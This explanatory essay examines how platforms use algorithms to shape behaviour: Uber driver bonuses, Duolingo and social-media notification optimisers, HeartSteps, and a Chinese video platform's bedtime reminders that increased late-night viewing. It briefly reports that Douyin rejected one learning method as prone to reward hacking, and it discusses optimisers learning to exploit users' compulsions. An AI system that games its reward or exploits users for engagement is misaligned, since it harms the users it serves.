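The formula holds only for drivers who reach the trip goal. A driver who stops at 49 trips has earned $490, when one more trip would have brought her to $600, and the company has had 49 trips without paying a bonus. A driver who is still short of the goal should multiply the bonus by her chance of getting it. If she has completed 48 trips and has an even chance of fitting in two more, the $100 bonus is worth $50 to her.

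Drivers suspect Uber of lowering their chance of earning a trip bonus. The Rideshare Guy warns that requests can suddenly stop, or take a driver far away, when she is five trips short. Uber would save money by doing this, but the evidence is anecdotal, and a driver close to a bonus notices a quiet half-hour that she would have ignored earlier in the week. A fair test would compare the requests sent to drivers who are close to a bonus with those sent to drivers who are not, at the same time and place.

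In June 2024 Uber announced that drivers would now complete a Quest by earning a set amount instead of by making a set number of trips (Giles, 2024, *Quest Goals*). If the target is *E* and a driver has already earned *e*, each further dollar is worth 1 + *B* / (*E* − *e*) dollars, where *B* is the bonus. For a $100 bonus at $500, that is $1.33 when she has earned $200 and $6 when she has earned $480, so the incentive near the end is as strong as under a trip goal. A trip goal makes short trips attractive because every trip counts once, whereas under an earnings goal a $30 trip counts three times as much as a $10 one. According to the announcement, the new goals also keep drivers' earnings "top of mind".

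Drivers may respond to either kind of Quest because of the money, the pull of an unfinished goal, or both. The $330 message is a cleaner test because the last $10 before $330 is worth the same as the next $10. A driver who had decided to stop but carries on to reach $330 is responding to something other than pay. That could be the interruption rather than the goal, since any interruption might make some people reconsider. To isolate the goal's effect, Uber would have to randomly assign drivers to see the $330 message, a plain "Are you sure?" or no message. If Uber ran such a test, it doesn't seem to have published the result.

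### Do drivers work towards a daily income?

The $330 message makes most sense if drivers aim for a daily income, and economists have debated since the 1990s whether they do. Standard theory predicts that taxi drivers work longer on days when hourly pay is high. In 1997, Colin Camerer and colleagues found that New York drivers worked fewer hours on those days. They attributed this to income targeting, in which a driver has a daily sum in mind, feels anything less as a loss, and goes home once she has earned it, so she works longest when hourly pay is lowest.

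Henry Farber replied with data on other New York drivers. According to the review in *The Impact of Behavioral and Economic Drivers on Gig Economy Workers* (Allon, Cohen and Sinchaisri, 2023), his 2005 and 2008 papers found that drivers were more likely to stop once they reached a target income, but he concluded that the result was not robust. His 2015 paper linked stopping to the hours a driver had already worked. This is a serious problem for the targeting theory, because drivers who have earned a lot have usually been driving for a long time and may stop because they are tired.

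Measurement error alone can also produce the pattern that Camerer and colleagues reported. Researchers often calculate a day's hourly wage by dividing the takings by the hours worked, so a record that overstates the hours makes the day look both longer and worse paid than it was.

The dispute continued after Farber. In 2011 Crawford and Meng proposed that drivers have targets for both hours and income, and that the one they reach second has more influence on when they stop. In 2021 Thakral and Tô accounted for hours worked and still found income targeting, with recent earnings mattering most.

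Allon and colleagues suggest that both sides are partly right. Their New York data, from an American ride-hailing company, included the pay offered to drivers who stayed at home, which records of completed trips leave out. Higher pay made drivers more likely to work and made them work longer, as the standard theory predicts. But drivers who had already earned more that day or week were less inclined to continue, as if nearing a goal. Those who had recently worked long hours were more inclined to continue. The researchers call this inertia, and tiredness can't explain it.

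If drivers do stop near an earnings target of their own, a company can gain by showing them another one just above what they have earned. A driver who stops at $300 on a busy night gives up her best-paid hours, so a push to continue may help her. On a slow night, the same push gets her to work for poor pay. The $330 message refers only to what she has earned so far, so it doesn't help her tell a busy night from a slow one. It may also work best on beginners. In another 2016 study, Sheldon found that Uber drivers' tendency to work more when pay is high strengthened over time, so any habit of stopping at a target may fade with experience.

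*The Incentive Game Under Target Effects in Ridesharing* models drivers who aim for an earnings target. In the model, a higher bonus rate does not always lead to longer hours, because better-paid drivers reach their target sooner. A company may then do best by leaving part of its bonus budget unspent.

### Choosing who gets which bonus

A company that offers every driver the same bonus wastes much of the money. If the bonus is $100 for making more than 50 trips in a week, a driver who usually makes 55 collects it without changing anything, and one who usually makes 20 ignores the offer. The company gets extra trips for its money only from drivers who usually make, say, 45. Wu and colleagues therefore want each target set just above a rider's usual number of trips.

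Wu and colleagues' method forecasts how many deliveries each rider would complete without a bonus, sorts riders into a few groups by recent activity, and assigns each group a bonus plan. With five groups and 108 possible plans for each, there are about 15 billion combinations, and an algorithm picks the one expected to produce the most deliveries within the budget. Estimating how riders respond to bonuses is harder than forecasting what they would do without them. A randomised trial of nine offers on five groups would take 18 weeks, longer than the campaign it was meant to guide, so the method runs a pilot of one to four weeks and uses past records to fill in the rest. Wu and colleagues tested the method on the records of 3,000 riders and on simulated responses, but not in a live rollout, so its effect on riders' hours and pay is unknown.

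If targets follow a driver's recent trip volume, a week of extra work raises the next target, which economists call a ratchet effect. This would explain a common complaint that later offers require more effort for less pay after a driver completes a bonus challenge. *Gamification and work games* (Vasudevan and Chan, 2022) analysed 157 threads on a forum for Uber drivers and found some drivers reporting this. Their accounts are consistent with a ratchet effect but don't establish that Uber bases Quest targets on recent volume.

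Uber's published work concerns a larger decision, how much to spend in each city on each type of incentive. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Marketplace Optimization at Uber Using Causally-Informed Machine Learning*, describe a system that replaced spreadsheets which staff had adjusted from experience. It runs every week:

1. A neural network predicts how drivers and riders will respond to each incentive, using Uber's A/B tests and past data from its cities.
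2. A simpler model turns the predictions into smooth curves, on which every extra dollar buys something but less than the dollar before.
3. An optimizer divides a fixed budget among cities and incentives to raise the company's objective as far as possible.

In tests on past data, the best version improved the return on an additional dollar by 9.23% in the United States and 2.59% in Brazil compared with a baseline model. That is a gain for Uber, and the paper gives no figures for drivers' hours or pay. This kind of measure also can't distinguish a driver who has worked out that the last two trips are worth $60 each from one who feels compelled to complete a progress bar, because both look like good value. A system that used it to choose individual drivers could come to favour the second kind without anyone intending it, which would be learned exploitation. None of the published systems described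 here is known to do this.

Some companies predict how individual drivers will respond to incentives. Since 2017, the Chinese company DiDi has run contests between teams of three to eight drivers, with a live leaderboard. *Predicting Individual Treatment Effects of Large-scale Team Competitions in a Ride-sharing Economy* (2020) describes models that estimate how much taking part would affect each driver.

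But DiDi has also built a system that ignores who the driver is. *D3-Subsidy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes extra payments for accepting particular orders, under a daily cap on total spending. The algorithm sets one number for the whole city and can update it about every two minutes. The extra payment is that number multiplied by what the order earns the platform, up to a limit. At a setting of 0.1, an order that earns DiDi 20 yuan carries 2 yuan extra for any driver. DiDi avoids personalised payments partly because calculating one for every pair of driver and order would take too long, and partly because they raise concerns about fairness.

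The Lyft system in *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms* (2021) is designed to offer the same expected bonus to every driver it sends to the same place. Drivers usually can't tell which method a platform uses to set their incentives. Rosenblat and Stark found that Uber offered some drivers a guaranteed hourly income if they accepted 90% of requests, completed a trip an hour and stayed online for at least 50 minutes of every hour. Uber did not disclose how it chose these drivers, and support staff said only that it rotated the guarantees to be fair.

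### Effects on hours and earnings

In a live A/B test, DiDi's new payment system produced 1.59% more completed rides than the existing one for the same budget. This is good evidence that the system works for DiDi, but it doesn't show whether drivers earned more per hour. During the team contests, drivers' daily revenue rose by 22% on average, but these drivers had volunteered and may have planned a busy week anyway. Revenue can also rise because people drive for longer, even if their hourly pay stays the same.

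Even a randomised test can mislead, because drivers compete for the same passengers, as with the surge map. Suppose two drivers make five trips each. A bonus then leads one to make six, and the other makes only four because fewer passengers are left. The first driver now makes 50% more trips than the second, but the total is still ten. Chen and colleagues at Uber warn that such spillovers can make an A/B test grossly overestimate an incentive's effect on the whole market, and they correct their results with an economic model.

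One remedy is to switch whole regions between schemes from week to week. Sinchaisri, in *Designing and Sequencing Incentives for Gig Economy Workers*, did this for two months in 30 regions served by a Thai food-delivery platform. Bonuses for time spent online generally bought extra hours more cheaply than bonuses for completed orders. Workers' response to a scheme also depended on the previous week's scheme. In Sinchaisri's model, this is because working more one week makes it easier to start again the next, but a generous week makes the following one feel like a loss.

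The evidence on ordinary pay is firmer. In an experiment in Boston, randomly chosen Uber drivers could take a contract that reduced or removed Uber's fee. A 1% rise in pay led them to work about 1.2% more hours, whereas strict income targeting predicts fewer hours. This result may not apply to trip bonuses, which pay a lump sum for reaching a goal rather than a higher rate on every trip.

There appear to be no independent estimates of how goal bonuses affect drivers' hours or earnings. All the measurements above relied on the company's cooperation or data, and most of them track what the company gets for its money. Allon and colleagues calculate that a company which took drivers' habits into account could get 22% more capacity at no extra cost, or the same capacity for 30% less. These figures come from simulations, and the 30% saving is money that drivers would otherwise have received. *Peer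 Information and Incentives in the Gig Economy*, a registered trial led by a researcher at Columbia University, should help. The plan is to give each driver, in random order, a period with no bonus, one with a bonus for reaching a target and one with a bonus proportional to the work done. Comparing these periods could show whether the target itself adds anything. The trial was due to run until the end of December 2026.

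### How drivers respond

Some drivers in Vasudevan and Chan's forum study accepted the game on Uber's terms. They called long repetitive work towards a Quest "grinding", and one compared it to an addiction in which you suddenly find yourself accepting Quests that aren't worth the effort. Others treated Uber as the opponent and shared ways to beat it:

- In "Mario Karting", named after the racing game, a driver enters a surge area to secure the flat bonus, then leaves for a neighbouring town and collects it on an ordinary trip.
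- "Longhauling" means taking a longer route after the passenger's price is fixed, so that the extra pay comes out of Uber's share. Drivers preferred to try it on tourists.
- "Shuffling" means avoiding a passenger for five minutes to collect the $5 no-show fee.
- "Cherry picking" means turning down poor trips. Uber's loyalty scheme shows trip details in advance only to drivers who accept 85% of requests, so one driver accepted nearly everything else in order to refuse short airport runs.

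Drivers also defend themselves without tricks. The Rideshare Guy's *Uber Quest Review* advises looking at the bonus per ride as well as the total, which is a good way to resist the pull of a progress bar. Rosenblat and Stark found that forum members warned newcomers not to chase the surge, and that some drivers kept their own trip logs or dashboard video. One driver used his footage to recover pay that Uber had cut after a passenger complained about the route.

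Drivers who post on forums are probably more engaged and more aggrieved than most, so these studies can't show how common these tactics are. Not all of the tactics are resistance to Uber, since passengers pay directly for shuffling, and forum members argued about whether it was fair to honest drivers. Longhauling may slow passengers down, although drivers described looking for routes that were longer in distance but took no more time. Uber can also close a loophole by changing the rules. Where it now fixes a driver's pay before she accepts the trip, a detour probably earns her nothing extra.

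## Notifications whose wording and timing are chosen by algorithms

Unlike ride-hailing companies, which can pay drivers to keep working, the language app Duolingo does not pay people to practise, so its daily reminders rely on their wording and timing. Both are forms of choice architecture, and algorithms now control them at several large platforms. Duolingo's algorithm picks which message a learner sees. Systems at Facebook, LinkedIn, Twitter and the Chinese video app Douyin have decided whether to send a notification at all.

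### How Duolingo picks a reminder

Duolingo's staff write the reminders and add a new one to the pool only if it does well in an experiment on a small number of learners. The app used to choose from this pool at random. In about 2019, its engineers replaced the random draw with a bandit algorithm, which Yancey and Settles (2020) describe in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*. According to Duolingo's blog post *Hi, it's Duo*, the engineers began with the results of about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. A reminder succeeds if the learner completes a lesson, and Duolingo's published data record whether this happened within two hours.

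An ordinary bandit algorithm would have overrated some messages that suit only certain people, such as those who have bet the app's virtual currency on keeping up their practice. These people tend to complete a lesson whatever the app sends them, so their messages look more persuasive than they are. The algorithm would also have settled on its best message and repeated it, although in the 200 million records a reminder worked best on someone who had never seen it.

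The algorithm handles both problems each time it chooses a message:

1. It removes the messages for which the learner isn't eligible today. These are the "sleeping" options of the title. One might be reserved for Mondays, for example.
2. It looks up a score for each remaining message. Let *μ*⁺ be the share of people who completed a lesson after receiving the message, and *μ*⁻ the share among people who were eligible for it but received a different one. The score is the relative difference, *s* = (*μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻) / *μ*⁻.
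3. It marks down any message this learner has seen before. If she last saw it *d* days ago, the adjusted score is *s* − *p* × (½)^(*d*/*h*), where *p* is the full penalty and *h* is the number of days in which the penalty halves. The message "recovers" as the penalty shrinks.
4. It draws a message at random, with a probability proportional to e^(adjusted score/*τ*). A small *τ* makes it favour the top message heavily, and a larger one leaves more room for trying the others.

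In a hypothetical example, 40% of people complete a lesson after a message reserved for devoted learners, but so do 40% of equally devoted learners who get another message, so the reserved message scores 0. A plain message with a success rate of 10.3%, against 10% for comparable people, scores 0.03 and ranks higher. With a penalty of 0.04 that halves every ten days, the plain message's score is −0.01 just after the learner has seen it, 0.01 after ten days and 0.02 after twenty. Duolingo took the shape of this curve from its model of how learners forget words.

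Yancey and Settles report that the bandit raised the number of daily active users by 0.5% and new-user retention by 2%. These gains are small, but they came only from matching messages to people and spacing out repeats, since the messages in the pool had already passed a test. The best message varied by course: "Time for [language]" worked very well for people learning Chinese but was usually not the best choice for people learning English.

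Duolingo's bandit, like the one in the invented exercise app, isn't penalized if a message drives people away later. It is penalized for repetition because stale messages stop working, not because they might annoy people. The experiment tracked retention, so it could have detected some of that damage, but it couldn't show how people felt about coming back. Duolingo jokes that most of us have swiped away one of its reminders and "probably felt a bit guilty in the process".

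### Streaks and the fear of losing them

Many of the reminders refer to the learner's streak, the number of consecutive days she has practised. Missing a day resets it to zero. Deconstructor of Fun, which analyses the games business, quotes a reminder from one of Duolingo's cartoon characters: "It would be a bummer to lose that 36 day streak. Just saying."

The usual explanation for why streaks motivate people is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky estimated in 1992 that people weigh losses roughly twice as heavily as gains. On day 37, a Spanish learner can add one day to her count by doing a lesson or lose 36 by skipping it, so the counter turns a skipped lesson into a large loss. But she keeps all the Spanish she has learned, and the number of days she could lose grows even though tomorrow's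 lesson is worth no more than today's.

Comparing people with long streaks to everyone else is a weak test of whether a streak counter makes people practise more, because keen learners would practise more without one. Silverman and Barasch (2023) ran better tests in *On or Off Track*, seven studies that varied how a log displayed people's past behaviour. People were more likely to continue an activity when the log highlighted an unbroken streak than when it highlighted a broken one, even if they had done the same things. The effect was stronger when people blamed themselves for the break and weaker when they could repair the streak.

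In Silverman and Barasch's research, the log of an activity changed people's behaviour even though the activity itself stayed the same. They conclude that keeping a streak alive becomes a goal in itself. Loss aversion may contribute, but it isn't needed to explain their results, since a person can pursue a goal without dreading its loss.

Streaks can also backfire, because someone who has lost one has less reason to return. Duolingo sells or gives learners a "streak freeze", which covers a missed day. It has reported that learners who could take a weekend off without losing their streak were slightly more likely to be back a week later. If people practised only because they feared losing their streak that day, removing the threat should have made them practise less. The protection seems to work because more people still have a streak to keep, which is kinder to learners and also good for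 the company's figures.

### Deciding whether to send anything

Duolingo's bandit chooses which message to send, but not whether to send one. *Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which draws on work at Twitter (now X), explains that an algorithm that scores only the immediate response will always send, because any notification it sends has some chance of being opened. Its scoring leaves out the later effects, when people tire of notifications or switch them off. Companies usually patch this with hand-made rules, such as a daily limit.

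Twitter's alternative was reinforcement learning, with the expected number of future opens as the objective. Let *q* be the chance that a user opens a particular notification. Let *V*ₒ, *V*ᵢ and *V*ₙ be the later opens to expect from her if she opens it, ignores it or never gets it. Sending is worthwhile when

*q*(1 + *V*ₒ) + (1 − *q*)*V*ᵢ > *V*ₙ, or *q* > (*V*ₙ − *V*ᵢ) / (1 + *V*ₒ − *V*ᵢ).

If the three values were 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0, the system should hold back any notification with less than an 8.3% chance of being opened.

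To estimate these values, O'Brien and colleagues looked at runs of opened or ignored notifications in Twitter's logs. People opened fewer notifications than usual after ignoring several in a row, and more than usual after opening several in a row. Some of this pattern is coincidence, because a person who opens notifications only at weekends produces long runs of both kinds whatever Twitter sends. The researchers had no experiment to separate cause from coincidence, so they guessed what fraction of the pattern was causal and tried policies based on different guesses.

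The researchers then tested the policies on users for 33 days against Twitter's existing rule, which sent a notification if its predicted chance of being opened passed a fixed threshold. The best learned policy was based on the assumption that a fifth of the pattern was causal. It sent fewer notifications, and slightly more people used Twitter each day. Policies based on a larger causal share sent about 13% fewer notifications and lost some daily users.

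But the policy with the most daily users was the one that sent everything up to the daily limit. It had 0.41% more daily users than the existing rule, and 0.50% more when the researchers also raised the limit by two. Its open rate fell by 12 to 16%, but a drop would happen even if nobody were annoyed, because the policy added the least promising messages. No policy significantly changed how many people kept notifications on, though people rarely change this setting, so a month may be too short to detect an effect. On the company's main measure, the test gave no reason to send fewer notifications, and the case for doing so rested on harm that hadn't yet shown up.

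Facebook had deployed a similar system earlier. In *Horizon*, Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018) describe a model that estimates the long-run value of sending each notification and of dropping it, and sends it if the value of sending is higher by a large enough margin. Activity and interactions on Facebook count toward the value, and each notification sent counts against it. A separate controller kept the share of notifications sent close to that of the previous system. Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity but give no figures.

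LinkedIn put the same trade-off into a simple formula. In the system that Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe, the reward at each decision is

*r* = *w*₁ × visits + *w*₂ × clicks − *w*₃ × notifications sent.

The company chooses the weights. When the researchers raised the weight on visits, the policies they trained sent more.

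LinkedIn trained the system on a week of past records rather than on live users, because a half-trained policy might bombard them with notifications. But the records contain few examples of some actions, and a model can badly overestimate what those would achieve. LinkedIn tested one version that corrected for this and one that didn't. The uncorrected version sent 7.7% more notifications than the old system, and weekly users fell by 0.69%. This is some evidence that bad notifications drive people away, although the click rate also fell by 7.8%, so the policy may have done the damage by choosing worse notifications as well as by sending more. LinkedIn gave the corrected version to all its users.

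### Newer systems

*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to LinkedIn's earlier notification system. A decision transformer learns from past records which actions tended to come before which levels of results. LinkedIn then sets a target of good results, for instance around the 70th percentile, and uses the model to choose the action that goes with it. The possible actions are sending a push notification, adding a number to the app's icon or doing nothing.

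Douyin's system also decides when it will next consider contacting each person. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system runs across the whole app, which has over a billion users. The system's objective is active days minus a weighted count of people who switch notifications off, and the company can change the weight without retraining the model.

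| System | Raises the score | Lowers the score | Result against the earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, O'Brien and colleagues | Future opens | Ignored notifications, through fewer later opens | 33 days: 5.8% fewer sent, daily users +0.20% |
| LinkedIn, Prabhakar and colleagues | Visits and clicks | A fixed charge per notification | 1.7% fewer sent, visits +0.24% |
| LinkedIn, Ocejo and colleagues | Visits and clicks | A charge that adapts to volume | One week: 1.7% fewer sent, visits +0.72% |
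| Douyin, Zhang and colleagues | Active days | Notifications switched off | 14 days: 1.9% fewer switch-offs, active days +0.28% |

The gains are small in percentage terms, but Douyin's would add 2.8 million days of use to every billion. They also came with fewer notifications or fewer people turning notifications off, which is better for users than sending more. In all four cases, however, the system takes annoyance into account only as far as the company has set a penalty for it. If a user finds the messages tiresome but keeps opening them, the only penalty is whatever the system applies for sending.

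Douyin's system also learned a pattern that nobody seems to have written into it. If a normally active user hasn't opened the app by the evening, the system becomes more likely to send a notification. It becomes less likely to send one to people who rarely use the app, because they are unlikely to open it whatever it sends. This makes sense as a way to raise active days, but it also makes a regular user who takes a day off a prime target that night. The objective doesn't distinguish between a user who forgot about the app and one who is trying to use it less.

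The same system made very dense bursts of notifications rarer. One of its components cut the share of users who got more than 30 notifications a day by 9.3% and the share who got none by 4.1%. Zhang and colleagues didn't use a more powerful learning method for scheduling, partly because it was prone to reward hacking (raising the score in ways the designers didn't intend).

*HGenPush* (2026) reports that a new notification system at Kuaishou, a rival of Douyin, raised daily users by 0.181% and time in the app by 0.148%. Instagram uses models trained on clicks and time spent to decide who gets a notification, when it arrives and what it contains, according to Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025). Meta found that such models can keep choosing the same friend or type of post until notifications feel like spam and people turn them off. It added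 a written rule that multiplies a notification's score by a number below 1 if it resembles a recent one. With a factor of 0.7 for another post by the same friend, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.07. Meta says the rule cut the number of notifications and raised the click rate, but gives no figures.

Meta also sees a later role for language models in rephrasing notifications. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) notes that machine-written messages are hard to judge from past records, which contain no responses to wording that has never been sent. People who allow notifications are also more engaged than the marginal users whom platforms most want to influence. The paper recommends treating limits on opt-outs and complaints as hard constraints. That would be stricter than the systems in the table, where enough extra visits can outweigh some people turning notifications off.

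### HeartSteps: the same technique for walking

HeartSteps, an app built by university researchers, sends suggestions to take a short walk or get up from a chair. In the first trial, 37 sedentary adults used it for 42 days. Each participant picked five times of day for possible suggestions, and the app sent one with a probability of 30% at each time unless the person was unavailable. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, which reanalyses the data, gives already walking as an example of being unavailable.

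*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (Klasnja et al., 2019) reports a trial that randomized when to send physical activity suggestions, so the same people could be compared with and without one. A suggestion added about 35 steps, or 14%, over the next half-hour, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The effect faded as the trial went on.

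A learning algorithm took over in the second version. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes this version, which was designed for a 90-day trial in people with mildly raised blood pressure. The algorithm uses Thompson sampling, like the invented exercise app in the first section, but its reward is the logarithm of the number of steps the person takes in the next 30 minutes. It considers the temperature and the person's location and recent activity, and sends nothing if the person may be driving.

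People in the first trial seemed to respond less after many recent suggestions, so the algorithm keeps a running "dosage". At each of the five daily decision times, it multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the previous decision time. A single suggestion loses half its weight in just under three days. The algorithm estimates how much another suggestion would reduce later walking at the current dosage, and it is more likely to send one when the immediate benefit is more likely to exceed that reduction. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) classes the algorithm as a bandit with an estimate of future value added to its reward, which puts it between the two methods.

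HeartSteps is technically similar to Twitter's system. Both hold back a message when it would weaken the response to later ones, and neither measures irritation directly. HeartSteps differs in that its aim, more walking, is what participants signed up for, and they pick the times. In *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the protocol for a year-long HeartSteps trial, they also use the app to set their own activity goals. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) describes similar systems built for tooth brushing and for cutting down on cannabis.

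The 30-minute step count is an imperfect measure, even though the aim is good. Someone who walks at three o'clock because of a suggestion may skip the walk she would have taken at six, and the count would still record a gain. The evidence is also thin by commercial standards. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) implies that no HeartSteps deployment has had more than about 150 participants, far too few to detect effects as small as those in the table. It is also unclear whether the algorithm truly adapts to individuals, a question that *Did we personalize?* (2023) examines.

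### What an open leaves out

O'Brien and colleagues concede that opening a notification doesn't mean the user gets any value from it. A completed Duolingo lesson is closer to what a learner wants, but a count of completed lessons can include the easiest lesson in the course, done just before midnight to save a streak. The number of people who switch notifications off is also a poor measure of annoyance, because many put up with promotional messages to avoid missing one from a friend.

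A company could learn more by asking a random sample of users, some hours after a notification, whether they were glad to get it, and comparing the answers under different policies. People don't always know what is good for them, and those who reply may differ from those who don't, but the answers would at least distinguish reminders that users welcomed from nagging that worked. The published tests at Twitter, LinkedIn and Douyin don't report any such surveys. Researchers in the year-long HeartSteps trial planned to interview participants at the end about their experience.

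## A bedtime reminder that increased late-night viewing

The notification systems at Twitter, LinkedIn and Douyin were designed to bring people back to an app. In a randomised field experiment in spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms instead reminded some users to go to bed, and the reminders increased their late-night viewing. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), who analysed the experiment, argue that the recommendation algorithm learned from users' responses to the reminders and then picked videos that kept them watching longer. There is strong evidence for the increase, but less direct evidence for this explanation.

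### The campaign and its results

The platform has more than 400 million daily users. Its app plays one video after another, and a typical user spends around 1.8 hours a day on it and gets about 400 videos. For the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded clips, generally under 30 seconds long, telling viewers in a friendly tone that it was late and time to sleep.

The recommender scores videos for each user and shows the ones that score highest. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform added a small bonus to the reminders' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The bonus ended for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed. Everyone else kept the ordinary ranking, which occasionally included a reminder. The researchers compared 100,000 users from each group and followed them for another eight weeks.

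During the campaign, users in the boosted group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group and 2.18% more time overall. The two groups had been practically identical the week before.

These averages understate the effect on people who saw a reminder, because only 18.5% of the boosted group received one, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the reminders account for the whole difference, they raised late-night use by about 93% among people who got one because of the boost. The researchers calculate that the boost changed at most one in 400 of a day's recommendations. The share was smaller over the whole campaign, since each user got at most one boosted reminder.

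The effect shrank after the campaign but lasted for weeks. The researchers' weekly estimates, which differ slightly from the daily ones above, are:

| | Campaign week | Week 1 after | Week 4 after | Week 8 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Overall use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | No clear difference |

The late-night increase is still well outside the range of chance in week 8. The overall increase is less certain, because after the campaign it is never much more than twice its standard error.

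It would not be surprising if people had ignored the reminders, but that should have left their viewing unchanged, not increased it. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) describes a court complaint alleging that a time-limit tool cut teenagers' use of TikTok only from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. In the same documents, an executive called the app's videos urging people to take a break "not altogether effective". TikTok replied that the complaint relied on misleading quotes and outdated documents, according to KEYT.

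### Forced exploration

Like a bandit, a recommender needs some exploration to correct its mistakes. Luo, Yao and Zhang think the platform's recommender had done too little of it with celebrity videos, and that the campaign made up for this by accident. They call this forced exploration. It works as follows:

1. The recommender estimates from past viewing how much each user likes celebrity videos. For some users the estimate is too low.
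2. It shows these users few such videos, so it collects little evidence that could correct the estimate.
3. The boost puts a celebrity clip into the feed that would otherwise have ranked too low to appear.
4. Users respond to the clip, and their responses enter the data on which the recommender trains.
5. The recommender raises its estimate for celebrity videos and for related categories.
6. After the boost ends, the feed suits these users better, and they watch for longer.

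The researchers' model also explains why ordinary viewing would not have corrected the mistake. Let *m* be the share of celebrity content in the feed and *θ* the share at which the user would watch most. New evidence moves the estimate to (1 − *ω*)*m* + *ωθ*, where *ω* is the weight of that evidence. Because changing a recommendation policy is costly, the platform acts only if the estimate moves by more than a threshold.

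Suppose that *m* is 0.2, *θ* is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.1 (these numbers are invented). Routine viewing, with a weight of 0.1, moves the estimate to 0.23, which is too small a shift to change the feed. Campaign data, with a weight of 0.5, move it to 0.35, which is enough. In the model, viewing rises with 1 − (*θ* − *m*)², a measure of how well the feed matches the user. The campaign data raise this measure from 0.91 to about 0.98.

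### Did the algorithm change, or the viewers?

The researchers could not look inside the recommender, so they tested the explanation by its consequences. One was that the effect would outlast the campaign. It lasted at least eight weeks, but should have disappeared soon after the campaign if the clips had merely been a novelty or had reminded people that late-night videos are fun. A habit could last that long too, however. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports that temporary payments for using social media less had lasting effects, which suggests that use is habit-forming. A few late nights in the campaign week might have led to more of them even if the algorithm played no part.

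The best evidence against a pure habit is that the feed changed, since habit alone would more likely have led people to watch more of the same mix of videos. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up a 3.9% larger share of the boosted group's recommendations than of the control group's (about 4.07% of the feed instead of 3.92%). Anime gained 2.5%, while books lost 2.4% and cars 1.8%. Across 38 categories, those that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the campaign gained the most.

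This result has weak points, however. Celebrity entertainment, the category about which the campaign gave the most direct evidence, gained only 0.6%. The recommender also uses the time of day. If it shows more games at night and more cars by day, people who stay up later will see more games even if it has learned nothing new about them. Comparing only the daytime feeds of the two groups would help rule this out.

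The researchers also considered whether the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, which should have made users more likely to play celebrity videos and similar ones when offered them. Users played a slightly larger share of the videos they were offered in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the recommender got better at choosing videos within each category, but it could also mean that users had become more willing to watch anything. Users spent the same amount of time on live streams, which the boosted ranking did not cover, so they had probably not grown more attached to the platform as a whole.

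The comparison between users is the weakest test. The algorithm should learn least about people who already get plenty of celebrity videos and those it has good reason to think are uninterested. The researchers divided users into fifths by how much celebrity content they had been shown. During the campaign, its share rose by 1.1% and 1.7% in the second- and third-highest fifths, by 0.6% in the lowest two, and not at all in the highest. This pattern fits the prediction, but no other fifth differed from the highest by a statistically significant amount, so it could easily be chance.

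A more direct test would show the reminders to two groups and keep one group's responses out of the training data. If late-night use rose equally in both, the algorithm's learning could not be the cause. Meta ran a similar test on Facebook Watch, its video service, described in *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023). It divided users into four groups by whether they saw exploratory videos from unfamiliar creators and whether the model that ranked their videos had trained on responses to such videos. Compared with users who had neither, those who got only the exploratory videos engaged 0.53% less, and those who got only the model trained on those responses engaged 0.28% more.

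Exploration data can therefore raise engagement by themselves, as Luo, Yao and Zhang's explanation requires, but the sleep campaign's effect seems large for this explanation. Exploratory videos made up about 6% of what Meta's users saw and yielded a gain of 0.28%, while the campaign changed a fraction of 1% of the feed and yielded a gain of 2.18%. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also reports that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often find no gain in engagement, or even a loss. The comparison with Meta is inexact because its 0.28% gain reflects what the model learned from other people's responses, and a user's own responses may improve their recommendations more. Forced exploration remains a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

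### What people wanted, or what kept them awake

If the explanation is right, the algorithm may have found videos that people were glad to discover, or ones that they couldn't stop watching when they meant to sleep. The researchers can't distinguish these cases with their model, because it defines a user's preference as the feed that leads her to watch the most.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare the problem to that of a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips. The guests may want more, or they may hope the host will take the bowl away. In the paper's model, each video may appeal to an impulse that makes the viewer watch the next one without deciding to. If it doesn't, she considers whether she wants to continue.

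Suppose a viewer wants ten videos on average, and each has a 50% chance of triggering the impulse. She then watches one more than she wanted, or 11 in all. A new feed might suit her so much better that she wants 18 and, with the one extra, watches 19. Or she might still want only ten, but the chance of triggering the impulse rises to 90%, so she watches nine extra and again reaches 19. The platform's records show the same increase in both cases.

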